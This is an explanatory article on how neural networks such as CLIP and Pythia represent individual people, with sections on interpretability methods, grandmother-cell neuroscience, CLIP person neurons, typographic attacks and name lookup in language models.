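# How neural networks represent individual people

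## What it means for a network to represent a person

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets from examples. When the examples concern people, the trained network usually holds information about some of them individually. A language model completes a sentence about Michael Jordan with the name of his sport. A face recognition network gives similar outputs for two photographs of the same woman, and an image generator draws a well-known politician from the name alone. Programmers did not enter these people, and the network contains no list where they can be looked up, so researchers have to find out what it holds by experiment. Many of the experiments come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a network does by examining its internal computations.

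A network's individual knowledge concerns one person only, such as the fact that Jordan played basketball. Its generic person knowledge concerns people in general or kinds of people, such as the fact that people have birthplaces or that the name Giovanni suggests an Italian. Separability is the degree to which these two kinds of knowledge are distinct in the network. The term has several senses, and each test for it can mislead, so it helps to start with how the networks work.

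### From prompt to prediction

Most current language models are transformers. Given the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each word here is one token. The model then converts each token into a vector called an embedding, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the embedding as a context-free definition. At this stage, the vector for "Jordan" is the same whether the text is about the player, the country or the river.

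The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. The running total at a given position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as two additions. With h for the residual stream, and leaving out a rescaling step:

h′ = h(previous layer) + Attention(h(previous layer))

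h(this layer) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the embedding plus the outputs of the layers so far. A researcher can therefore remove one contribution, or replace it with another, and then run the rest of the computation.

Attention moves information between positions. At "Jordan", each attention head (one of several that work in parallel) computes a query vector and compares it with key vectors at the current and earlier positions. A better match gives a position more weight, and the weights sum to one. The head then computes the weighted sum of the value vectors from those positions and writes the result into the residual stream at "Jordan". A head that places most of its weight on "Michael" brings information about the first name to the position of the surname, so the vector there can differ from the one in "the river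 Jordan". The MLP, or feed-forward layer, works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token, "of", into a probability for every possible next token. If "basketball" is the most probable, the information may have come from the name. The words "plays the sport of" may also have contributed, since they rule out most of the vocabulary by themselves.

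An MLP consists of many neurons. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) treats a neuron as a pair of vectors, one that detects a pattern in the residual stream and one that the neuron writes back when it detects the pattern. In an example of the detection step from *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), a neuron multiplies the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 by its weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and adds the products to get 0.666. A second neuron in the same layer, with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, gets a negative sum, which its activation function turns into zero, so the same input activates only the first neuron. In convolutional networks, which process images, "neuron" usually means a filter that slides across the image and produces a map of responses.

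Many neurons are polysemantic, the term that *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) applies to neurons that activate for several unrelated features. Researchers have therefore turned to studying features, which they usually treat as directions in the space of activations. To measure a feature, they multiply each number in the activation vector by the corresponding number in the direction and add up the products. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes neurons and attention heads, which are parts of the architecture, from features, which are hypotheses about the variables that a model uses. Calling a direction a "Michael Jordan feature" is therefore a claim that evidence can refute.

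One popular explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles. This causes interference, since activating one feature slightly activates other features with overlapping directions. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

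### One man, his kind, and people at large

Suppose a researcher finds a direction along which the vector at "Jordan" scores highly. The direction may represent Michael Jordan, basketball players, or any token that ends a person's name. A high score on this one prompt is consistent with all three.

Researchers can choose between them by varying the input. A representation of Michael Jordan the basketball player should respond to descriptions that omit his name, such as "the Chicago Bulls' number 23 in the 1990s", and should respond only weakly to LeBron James. If the direction represents basketball players, it should respond strongly to both men. If it represents people in general, it should also respond to Angela Merkel and to a newly invented name. A unit that responds just as strongly to Michael I. Jordan, a prominent statistician, tracks the name he shares with the basketball player.

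Beckmann and Queloz recount the best-known example of this kind of sorting. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that activated on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. A feature for bridges or famous landmarks could do the same. The researchers also confirmed that the feature reached its strongest activations only for this bridge, and that amplifying it made the model bring up the bridge in reply to unrelated questions. The feature did respond weakly to similar bridges, but people probably can't draw a sharp boundary between an individual and its kind either.

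### Localist and distributed codes

A network can represent individual people without dedicating a unit to any of them. The table shows two invented codes for the same four people.

| Person | Four units | Two units |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Serena Williams | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Barack Obama | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| Angela Merkel | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (−1, −1) |

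The four-unit code is localist because each unit stands for one person. The two-unit code is distributed. Its first unit separates sport from politics and its second separates men from women, so Jordan is represented only as a combination of categories. *Learning to See Analogies* (2020) defines the difference geometrically, with localist codes all at right angles to one another and distributed codes overlapping. The two-unit code fits the second definition because four codes in two dimensions must overlap.

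Both schemes have drawbacks. In the localist code, setting Jordan's unit to zero erases him without changing the other three people, but a fifth person needs a fifth unit, and the code does not show that Jordan and Williams are both athletes. In the distributed code, a new sportswoman is represented as (1, −1), so whatever the network has learned about sportswomen applies to her, but the network cannot distinguish her from Williams. Setting the first unit to zero also gives Jordan and Obama the same code, (0, 1).

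A direction can single out one person even when no single unit does. In the distributed code, the two units sum to 2 for Jordan, 0 for Williams and Obama, and −2 for Merkel, so a threshold of 1 on the sum picks out Jordan.

Experiments are needed to determine which scheme trained networks use. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) notes that researchers commonly assume distributed codes and so rarely test for selective units, although deep networks do learn such units under some conditions. Neuroscientists have a similar dispute over the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell devoted to one familiar person.

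### Taking an activation apart

In the toy codes the meaning of every unit is known in advance. In a real model it has to be discovered, and the most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here x is the activation vector, for instance the residual stream at "Jordan". The d's are the dictionary directions, which stay fixed after training, and b is a constant offset. The a's are the amounts of each direction in this x, and nearly all of them are zero. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used SAEs in which each amount stays at zero until it passes a learned threshold. Training penalises both the squared error of the reconstruction and the number of amounts above zero. As an invented example, an SAE might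 rewrite the vector at "Jordan" as 6 parts of a Michael Jordan direction, 3 parts of basketball and 1 part of "end of a personal name".

The clean division into individual, kind and person in that output may come from the SAE rather than the model. Barez and colleagues describe a failure called feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's direction and the general feature stops activating where it should. In the invented case, the SAE could reduce its penalty by folding basketball into the Jordan direction. The amount of basketball would drop to zero while the model's own activation stayed the same. A researcher who read only the amounts would wrongly conclude that the model represents Jordan without representing his sport. Two SAEs that differ only in their random starting point also often share fewer than half of their features. Rare features vary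 most, so features for all but the most famous people are especially unstable.

### Testing a claim of representation

Four properties count as evidence that a unit or direction represents a person: selectivity, decodability, necessity and sufficiency. Researchers test selectivity by varying the input, but they cannot try every input. Yona and colleagues looked for neurons devoted to single entities by ranking neurons on how strongly and steadily they activated across many prompts about the same entity. The ranking did not check how those neurons responded to other entities. In the language model Qwen2.5-7B, it selected the same neuron for Helen of Troy and for the city of Troy. When the researchers suppressed the selected neurons, this one passed their checks as a neuron for the city but failed them as a neuron for Helen. The word "Troy" probably contributed to its steady response to her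 name.

Information is decodable if a simple classifier can recover it from the activations. The usual classifier is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold, like the sum that picked Jordan out of the two-unit code. Feucht and Bau describe a stricter version that can read only k neurons, so setting k to 1 tests whether a single neuron is enough. What a probe's success shows depends on the comparison class. A probe trained to separate mentions of Jordan from mentions of politicians can succeed by detecting sport, but separating him from other basketball players requires information specific to him. Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

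Researchers find out what a model uses by interfering with it. Ablation suppresses a unit or direction to test whether the model needs it. The simplest form sets a unit to zero. In an image classifier that Feucht and Bau discuss, removing one unit that responded to snow cut accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 percent. To ablate a direction, Ferrando and colleagues altered every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none could write along that direction. Yona and colleagues went further and multiplied a neuron's activation by a negative number. When they set the Obama neuron to −3 times its normal activation, their score for recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump fell only from 1.0 to 0.996. Trump is a good control because suppressing a neuron for American presidents in general should have lowered both scores. The researchers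 found entity-specific losses for 131 of 200 entities in Qwen2.5-7B, and weaker effects in the six other models they tried.

Ablation can lead researchers to underestimate or overestimate a component's role. A model may store the same information in several places, so suppressing one changes nothing and the researcher wrongly dismisses it. Reversing a neuron's output not only removes its usual contribution but also adds the opposite vector to the residual stream, so the Obama result is better evidence that this neuron can influence facts about Obama than that the model depends on it.

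To test whether a representation is sufficient, researchers activate it where the person is absent and see whether the knowledge appears. Steering does this by adding a direction to the residual stream, x → x + αd, where α sets the strength. Ferrando and colleagues steered with features that indicate whether a name is familiar, using values of α about twice the length of the residual stream vector. A change that large might disturb a model whatever its direction, so they compared the results with those of ten randomly chosen SAE directions.

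Yona and colleagues injected activation into single neurons instead. They replaced the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the vector at X to the average over many entities, and then activated the neuron for the missing entity. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, a correct answer appeared among the five most likely next tokens 63.3 percent of the time. The figure was 1.8 percent when they activated another entity's neuron or used the average vector alone. The effect is strong, although they chose the best activation strength separately for each entity, which they acknowledge may exaggerate it. The average vector matters more for separability, because it supplies whatever entities have in common, while the question supplies the relation "spouse". The experiment therefore shows that the neuron is sufficient to pick out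 an individual when this generic content is present, but leaves open what the neuron could do without it.

A third intervention, patching, copies an activation from one prompt into another. Replacing the vector at "Messi" in "Lionel Messi plays the sport of" with the vector at "Jordan" from the original prompt may change the answer from soccer to basketball. If it does, the patched vector must have carried the sport, but a vector that encoded only "basketball player" would have had the same effect. A better experiment uses prompts about birthplace and patches between Jordan and LeBron James, who play the same sport but were born in different places.

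### Three senses of separability

The claim that a network's knowledge of individuals is separable from its knowledge of people in general can mean that the two occupy distinct units or directions, that an engineer could remove one without damaging the other, or that a network could learn one without learning the other. People who argue about separability often mean different things by it, and showing that it holds in one sense does not show that it holds in the others.

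The two-unit code shows that a person can have a distinct direction and still be impossible to remove cleanly. Jordan's direction, (1, 1), differs from the direction for sport, (1, 0). Removing it means subtracting from every person's code whatever lies along (1, 1). Williams and Obama keep their codes. Jordan becomes (0, 0), as intended, but so does Merkel, whose code lay along the same line in the opposite direction. The network has lost Merkel's profession and sex along with Jordan, and it can no longer represent any new person as a sportsman. Real models have far more than two dimensions, so the damage should usually be milder, but Barez and colleagues report that in practice, too, finding a mechanism and even confirming its causal role does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour.

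Deleting a person from a trained model can also have a different effect from withholding biographies before training. If a model were trained on ten thousand biographies that each gave a birthplace, an engineer could later delete any one of these people and the model would still predict that a stranger was born somewhere. Had the engineer withheld all ten thousand biographies, the model might never have learned to predict this. Testing this sense properly requires training models on different data and comparing them, which is expensive. Barez and colleagues single out one study that did so at a realistic scale, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained three models of 6.9 billion weights on differently filtered text and kept out knowledge related to biological hazards. A similar experiment on people could replace every real biography with an invented one. If the model still learned to predict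 birthplaces, then generic person knowledge would require examples of individuals, but those individuals would not have to be real.

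## Person neurons in image models trained with captions

The search for single units that represent individual people began in neuroscience, where a unit is one neuron, or several that an electrode cannot tell apart. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. The electrodes were in the medial temporal lobe, a part of the brain that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. In earlier recordings there, one unit had responded to pictures of Michael Jordan and another to three completely different images of Bill Clinton. The researchers wanted to know whether such units responded to the person or to some visual detail that the pictures shared.

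They first showed each patient about 94 pictures of celebrities, buildings, animals and objects, and noted which ones made a unit fire. In later sessions they showed three to eight different pictures of each subject that had produced a response. They measured consistency by how well a threshold on a unit's firing could separate the pictures of one subject from all the others, with 1 for perfect separation and about 0.5 for guessing. Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture. Of these, 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same subject, and for 38 of them the subject was a person.

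One unit scored 0.99 for the actress Halle Berry. It fired for photographs of her, a drawing of her and her written name. It also fired for photographs of her dressed as Catwoman, a role she had recently played, but not for images of someone else as Catwoman. This difference rules out a response to the costume or the film. The Berry unit was unusual, because only eight of the 132 responsive units responded to both an individual and the matching name.

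### The grandmother-cell debate

These recordings revived the hypothesis of the grandmother cell, a neuron that responds to one familiar person and nothing else. The name comes from a story the neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin told his students, in which a surgeon erases a patient's concept of "mother" by destroying the several thousand cells that represent it, then moves on to grandmother cells. The operation works only if none of those cells helps to represent anything else.

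Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not think they had found such cells. Some of their units responded to more than one person, and the patients saw only a tiny fraction of the things they could recognise. If a cell had a single preferred subject, the researchers would also have been very lucky to find that subject in a short session. In 2008 Quian Quiroga and three co-authors argued instead for sparse coding, in which each person activates a small share of the neurons, and each neuron responds to a small share of the people and things the patient knows.

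Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, estimated how small these shares are. They defined sparseness, a, as the fraction of all stimuli to which a neuron responds. For a grandmother cell in a brain that stores U things, a is 1/U, and for a fully distributed code it is 1/2. Suppose that a neuron responds to s of the S pictures in an experiment, and that every value of a was equally likely beforehand. The probability density of a is then

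f(a) = (S + 1) × C(S, s) × aˢ × (1 − a)ˢ′, with s′ = S − s

where C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s pictures from S. For a neuron that responds to one picture in 100, the most likely value of a is 1 percent. Waydo and colleagues assume that an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, so 1 percent would be 100 to 300 of them. A cell can therefore look like a Halle Berry cell throughout an experiment and still respond to a hundred things that the patient never saw.

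The full analysis accounted for every neuron in a session, including those that never responded. Across 1,425 units, it gave an average sparseness of 0.54 percent. At that sparseness, a typical stimulus would activate about 5 million of the region's roughly one billion neurons, and each neuron would respond to 50 to 150 different things. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) cites the same analysis for a figure below one million neurons, which is lower than the analysis's own estimates. Waydo and colleagues regard their sparseness figure as an upper bound, partly because they showed patients familiar people and places, which may evoke more responses. They also acknowledge that the neurons might signal how recent or familiar a stimulus is, rather than which person it shows.

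When a neuron responds to two people, the two are often connected. Rey and colleagues mention one that responded to Jennifer Aniston and to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the series *Friends*, and another that responded to Luke Skywalker and Yoda. Whether such neurons count as grandmother cells depends on the definition. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers defended grandmother-cell coding in a 2009 article, and Quian Quiroga and Kreiman replied in *Measuring sparseness in the brain* (2010). *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes Bowers's definition, in which each unit stands for a single familiar thing and plays no direct part in representing others. The Aniston neuron doesn't fit this definition because it also responded to Kudrow. Barwich's *The Value of Failure in Science* treats the grandmother cell as a failed idea that gave way to sparse coding. A commentary on Barwich's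 article objects that these neurons are grandmother cells under another name, since the activity of each can be given a meaning. But that meaning can be broader than one person. If the Aniston neuron stands for the cast of *Friends*, its activity is interpretable but does not identify Aniston.

### How captions train an image model

Researchers later found similar units in CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns from images and their accompanying text on the internet. CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that does the same for a text. As Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, explain, the model compares an image I with a text t by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

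sim(I, t) = M_image(I) · M_text(t) / (‖M_image(I)‖ ‖M_text(t)‖)

Training is contrastive, which means it adjusts both networks so that each image's representation becomes more similar to that of its own caption and less similar to those of the other captions in the batch.

Suppose a batch contains a photograph of Donald Trump at a lectern and the captions "Donald Trump speaks in Ohio", "Mike Pence speaks in Ohio" and "A chihuahua on a sofa". The network can rule out the third caption just by recognizing that the photograph shows a person. Sex, age and clothing do little to separate the two politicians, so the network can reliably choose the right caption only if it has learned something about what Trump looks like. Training therefore rewards the network for using the names in the captions, even though no one labels the faces.

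The contrastive method may not be essential. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) also looked at an earlier version of CLIP that learned by predicting text word by word, and its features seemed similar. This suggests that pairing images with captions produces these features.

### Spider-Man and Donald Trump

Goh and colleagues examined neurons in the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image network, in four models of different sizes. For each neuron, they looked at the dataset images that activated it most, an artificial image optimised to activate it, and which English words it responded to when shown as pictures. They were the first to report artificial neurons that respond to one person across photographs, drawings and written names, although they note that earlier models may contain undiscovered ones. For comparison, they show that a person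 detector in Inception v1, an older image classifier, responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

Their opening example is a Spider-Man neuron. It responds to photographs of people in the costume, to comics and drawings, and to the written word "spider". It also responds to actual spiders and to other heroes and villains from the Spider-Man films, so it would fail the kind of control that the Halle Berry unit passed.

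The researchers tested the neuron for Donald Trump more carefully. He was the only person for whom they found a neuron in every CLIP model. They divided the neuron's range of activation into equal intervals, drew images from each and sorted about 650 of them into categories by hand. They used these labels to estimate how likely an image is to belong to each category, given how strongly it activates the neuron. When the activation was more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90 percent of the images were related to Trump. Neuron activations have much thicker tails than a normal distribution, so such extreme values are less rare than they sound. The "related to Trump" category includes more than his face, since the neuron also responds to caricatures, effigies and "Make America Great Again" hats.

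This test measures precision, the share of strong activations that Trump accounts for. It reveals little about recall, the share of Trump images that activate the neuron, because any it missed would be hidden among the vast number of images with activations near zero. For a second test, the researchers therefore searched the web for photographs of eleven public figures, each "giving a speech at a microphone", removed those without a clear view of the face, and recorded the neuron's median response to each person. The shared setting helps distinguish a neuron for Trump from one for politicians or public speakers, which should respond to many of the eleven. This neuron responded most strongly to Trump and more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

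Some images pushed the activation below zero, including pictures of the musicians Nicki Minaj and Eminem, the video game Fortnite and Martin Luther King Jr. The researchers had only four images related to black and gay rights in their labelled set, so they collected the top ten search results for each term. Most of these produced activations between about −3 and −6 standard deviations; the responses to rainbow flags and photographs of King were more strongly negative. A detector for one man's appearance would not obviously respond differently to King than to other people, so the negative responses suggest that the neuron also places images on a scale of political and cultural association.

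### Associates, people without neurons, and written names

Many of the other person neurons have the same graded response. One for Barack Obama also fires, more weakly, for Michelle Obama. Goh and colleagues compare such a neuron to a landscape of associations in which the person is the tallest peak. They prefer to think of these neurons as the visual equivalent of topic features, which respond to words on related subjects in a language model. A strong activation is therefore informative, but a moderate one from the Trump neuron could come from a clear photograph of Pence or from an image only loosely connected to Trump, and other neurons have to distinguish the two.

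Most people CLIP can recognise have no neuron of their own. The network represents them with combinations of neurons, often ones for related subjects. The Trump neuron, for example, helps represent Pence. The main model has about 2,560 neurons in this layer, too few to cover colours, seasons, brands, animals and everything else in the captions and still have one for every public figure. Which people get one varies between models, but it seems to depend on how often a person appears in the data and how strongly people react to them. OpenAI collected the data in 2019, and Goh and colleagues think that data from 2016 would probably have produced a neuron for Hillary Clinton as well.

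The layer therefore uses something close to a localist code for a few very famous people and a distributed code for the rest. Knowledge of Trump is separable in the sense that one unit is largely devoted to him. Removing that unit would probably also remove part of the representation of Pence, and it might not remove Trump completely, since other neurons may respond to him too. Goh and colleagues report no experiment that settles this. They did test some emotion neurons by artificially raising their activation on a blank image, which made the image a better match for the corresponding emotion word. For the Trump neuron, their only evidence is its selectivity. Researchers have since suppressed and activated entity cells, the nearest equivalent in language models.

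A neuron's response to someone's written name is part of the evidence that it represents the person rather than a face, but it also means that the neuron can respond when the person is absent from the picture. Written words can also make CLIP misidentify objects, which Goh and colleagues exploited in what they call typographic attacks. CLIP's top answer for a photograph of a chihuahua was "Chihuahua", with a probability of 17.5 percent. When they overlaid the word "pizza" eight times, the top answer became "pizza", at 83.7 percent. In a test on 1,000 photographs, adding the word "trash" changed the classification to "waste container" 95.4 percent of the time, although the letters altered less than 8 percent of the pixels.

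These attacks show that CLIP can fail to distinguish a picture of a thing from a picture of the word for it, a distinction that is essential for identifying who appears in a photograph. The attacks used objects, so they do not show how often a written name would override a famous face. CLIP neurons can also respond to unrelated subjects whose names are spelled alike. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, much as the Troy neuron in a language model responded to both Helen and the city.

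### Traits in the same layer

In the same layer, Goh and colleagues found neurons for general traits of people, including gender, age and facial features such as moustaches. The gender neurons respond both to people who present as that gender and to concepts associated with it. For ethnicity, CLIP relies mostly on neurons for regions of the world. One of these responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". The researchers labelled more than 400 images for this neuron. Its strongest activations came mostly from flags, country names and similar national symbols, while its moderate activations seemed to be mostly about ethnicity. So a photograph of an unknown person can activate a neuron that also encodes a country, because of how the person looks.

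A trait neuron should respond to many people who share the trait, while the Trump neuron distinguishes between men of similar age in the same setting. The two kinds of neuron are therefore distinct, but they may not work independently. Among the region neurons, a general one often stays inactive when a more specific one applies. For instance, the United States neuron generally does not fire for places that the West Coast neuron covers. If neurons for people followed the same pattern, a neuron for men might respond less to Trump because he has his own neuron, and deleting that neuron would then also remove some generic information about him. Comparing the trait neurons' responses to Trump and to unknown men of his age would test this, but Goh and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

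### What sparse autoencoders have added

Since a single neuron often responds to several subjects, an SAE might find a cleaner representation of one person. Joseph and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of CLIP whose image network is a transformer rather than a convolutional network. Each SAE rewrote a vector of 768 numbers using a dictionary of 49,152 features. They amplified each feature and each neuron, and checked which of 5,000 words CLIP then matched to the image. In one late layer, they could steer the model towards about 550 of the words using a quarter of the features, but only about 50 using a quarter of the neurons.

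This is evidence that a larger dictionary gives finer control over concepts, but the concepts in their main examples are things like dragons and trees. One of their experiments used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, but it separated one generic trait from another and did not identify the people in them. Blond hair was distorting CLIP's classification of the faces as male or female, and suppressing features for blond hair raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 77.78 to 81.11 percent.

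Their work on typographic attacks is more relevant to written names. They suppressed 495 features that responded more strongly when an image contained overlaid text. Accuracy on three sets of attacked images rose from 66 to 72 percent, from 63 to 67 percent and from 54 to 79 percent, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 0.7 percentage points. The influence of written words is thus partly separable from the recognition of what an image depicts. A further experiment could suppress the same features to see whether a unit for a famous person stops responding to the name while still responding to the face.

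Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, also find components in CLIP that respond to lettering, and they offer a way to estimate what each component contributes. If y is the similarity between an image and a text, and aⱼ is the activation of component j, then the contribution of j is the drop in y when aⱼ becomes zero:

Rⱼ = y − y(with aⱼ = 0) ≈ aⱼ × ∂y/∂aⱼ

The approximation multiplies the activation by the rate at which y changes with that activation, which avoids running the model again for every component. It could estimate how much of the match between a photograph of Pence and a caption that names him depends on a component for Trump.

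Someone would first have to find such a component. Dreyer and colleagues trained their SAEs on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted mainly by kinds of object and animal, and chose the components' labels from the names of its categories. Any one politician is rare in such data, so an SAE is unlikely to learn a component for that person, and if it did, the label would probably name a category instead. Training an SAE on captioned news photographs, with people's names among the candidate labels, would improve the chance of finding components for individuals.

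## How a language model turns a name into an identity

A language model receives a name as a series of tokens, and usually no single token identifies the person. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but that is no reason to think someone called Michael Duncan did. To recall the right facts about a person, the model has to respond to the combination of tokens.

A model cannot reliably tell which full names belong to basketball players by adding up evidence from each token. Suppose every first name and surname has a basketball score, and the model classifies a person as a basketball player if their two scores sum to more than 1. Let m, j, t and d be the scores of Michael, Jordan, Tim and Duncan. If Michael Jordan (m + j) and Tim Duncan (t + d) both score more than 1, the four scores together exceed 2. Michael Duncan (m + d) and Tim Jordan (t + j) use the same four scores, so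 at least one of them must also score more than 1, whatever the individual scores are.

A neuron can respond to a full name without responding to either half alone, because its activation function turns negative sums into zero. For example, a neuron could add 1 for Michael and 1 for Jordan, then subtract 1. It would output 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan, which makes it a logical AND. A model with one such neuron for every person it represents would have a localist code for people. Researchers have looked for neurons like this in several models and reached different conclusions.

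### How Pythia looks up an athlete

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to explain, at the level of individual neurons, how the small open language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They gave it the sentence "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf" followed by a similar, unfinished sentence about another athlete. They started with several thousand athletes and kept 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 percent. The researchers acknowledge that the model may still have guessed some of these players' sports by luck.

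In the model's first two layers (0 and 1), attention heads copy the first name to the position of the surname. For two-token names, the result is close to the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector. These vectors record position, so "Duncan" as a first name differs from "Duncan" as a surname, but a sum cannot separate Michael Jordan from Michael Duncan. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 then convert the sum into a vector from which a linear probe can read the athlete's sport, and attention heads in later layers carry the sport to the end of the prompt.

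The researchers checked this account by removing parts of the model. They built a probe from the weights of one of those later heads, and it was about 90 percent accurate by layer 6. Accuracy fell only a little when they gave the model the name without a sentence before it. When they also replaced the output of every attention layer from layer 2 onwards with its average, the probe still picked the right one of three sports 85 percent of the time at layer 6. The model therefore looks up the sport whenever it reads the name, even if the prompt doesn't ask about sport.

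If the lookup depends on little besides the name, people who share a name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan and the statistician Michael Jordan, must start out with nearly the same vector. The researchers guess that the model either ignores the less famous man or forms a combined vector and uses the context to separate the two later. So at this stage the model has identified a name, which picks out one person only if it mostly refers to that person in the training text.

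### Two hypotheses about the lookup

The researchers proposed two ways the MLPs might perform the lookup. In the simpler one, single-step detokenization, many neurons would each act as an AND on the tokens of a name and output all the facts the model has stored about that person. One neuron could respond to several athletes' names, but the same set of neurons would produce all the facts about Michael Jordan. This would be close to having a separate unit for each individual.

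Google DeepMind's team tested three predictions of this hypothesis, and all three failed. One was that the five MLPs should not depend on one another's output, because each neuron works directly from the name tokens. But performance dropped significantly when the team replaced the output passed from one MLP to another with its average, especially when that output came from layer 2.

The hypothesis also implies that neurons important for one fact about Jordan are important for the others. The researchers chose nine facts, including his shirt number, his college state and his film *Space Jam*. They ablated one neuron at a time and measured how much the probability of each correct answer changed. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated. The exception was a moderate correlation between the year the NBA drafted him and the year he played at the Olympics, perhaps because both answers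 are years.

For the third prediction they needed to measure how much of an AND a neuron computes. Take a neuron's average activation for Michael Jordan, for other Michaels, for other Jordans, and for people with neither name. The non-linear excess is

excess = E(Michael Jordan) − E(other Michaels) − E(other Jordans) + E(neither)

A neuron's excess is its output for both tokens together, minus its output for each token alone, plus its output for neither. An AND neuron scores 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, while a neuron that just adds up the two tokens scores 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The researchers measured how much of each neuron's excess arose from its own activation function, and the median share was about 23 percent. Most of the AND was therefore already present in the neuron's input, so earlier neurons had computed it.

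The second hypothesis, hash and lookup, allows for such intermediate steps. A hash function turns similar inputs into unrelated outputs. The hypothesis is that the first few MLPs scramble the sum of the token vectors, so that the vectors for Michael Jordan and Michael Smith end up nearly at right angles, and that later MLPs map the scrambled vectors to facts. One neuron could then detect all baseball players, since two people's vectors would no longer overlap just because their names do. In its pure form, the hypothesis holds that the scrambling contains no knowledge of anyone. A network with random weights could do it, and the scrambling would treat Michael Duncan exactly as it treats Michael Jordan.

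The pure form of hash and lookup also failed. It predicts that a probe for sport should do no better than chance until the lookup layers begin, but accuracy on athletes left out of the probe's training data rose fairly smoothly, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The MLPs also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown combinations of the same first names and surnames, so the early layers had learned something about which names exist. But the MLPs do partly scramble the names. If an MLP were linear, its outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would have the same sum as those for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Most of the MLPs went 60 to 70 percent of the way to destroying this relationship completely. The researchers think a partial version of hash and lookup may be true, but found it very hard to design a test that could refute it.

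### A neuron for a kind and a search for the individual

The clearest neuron in the study, in layer 5, represented a kind of person: baseball players. Given a random baseball player and a random athlete from another sport, it responded more strongly to the baseball player 89 percent of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, so the model uses this neuron. But it also responded to the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links".

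One experiment tried to isolate the information specific to each athlete. The researchers removed from each athlete's vector every component that the vectors of the other 1,500 or so athletes could reproduce. When they applied the baseball neuron to what was left, it still separated baseball players from other athletes about 60 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. At first this looked like evidence that the neuron uses information specific to each person, such as "is Michael Jordan", to identify the sport.

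The researchers later realised that the result could be an illusion. Suppose each baseball player's vector is a shared baseball direction plus a large amount of random noise. The other athletes' vectors are noisy too, so removing everything they span may leave part of the shared direction behind, and the neuron could be responding to that part. Subtracting what other people share, an obvious way to separate individual knowledge from generic person knowledge, did not work here even with 1,500 people for comparison.

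The researchers think they mostly failed to reverse-engineer the lookup. They recommend treating the early MLPs as a table that assigns a vector to each known name, and studying those vectors rather than how the model computes them. There may be little structure to find, since no rule connects "Tim Duncan" with basketball and the model has to memorise each case. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) instead constructed MLPs that store chosen facts, partly because it remains unclear how trained models store facts.

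### The spelling fades

If early layers replace a name's tokens with a vector for the person, information about those tokens might become harder to find. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) observed this in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*. They trained linear probes to predict, from a vector, the current token, the next one, or one of the three before it. They applied the probes to thousands of prompts about people, places and other subjects that the models completed correctly.

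At most positions, the probes could still identify recent tokens after several layers. At the last token of a subject's name, they quickly lost the ability to identify both that token and the ones before it. In the name "Star Wars", for example, this drop occurred at "Wars" but not at "Star". The same drop occurred at the end of ordinary words that the model reads in pieces, such as "northeastern", so the process is not specific to people or even to names.

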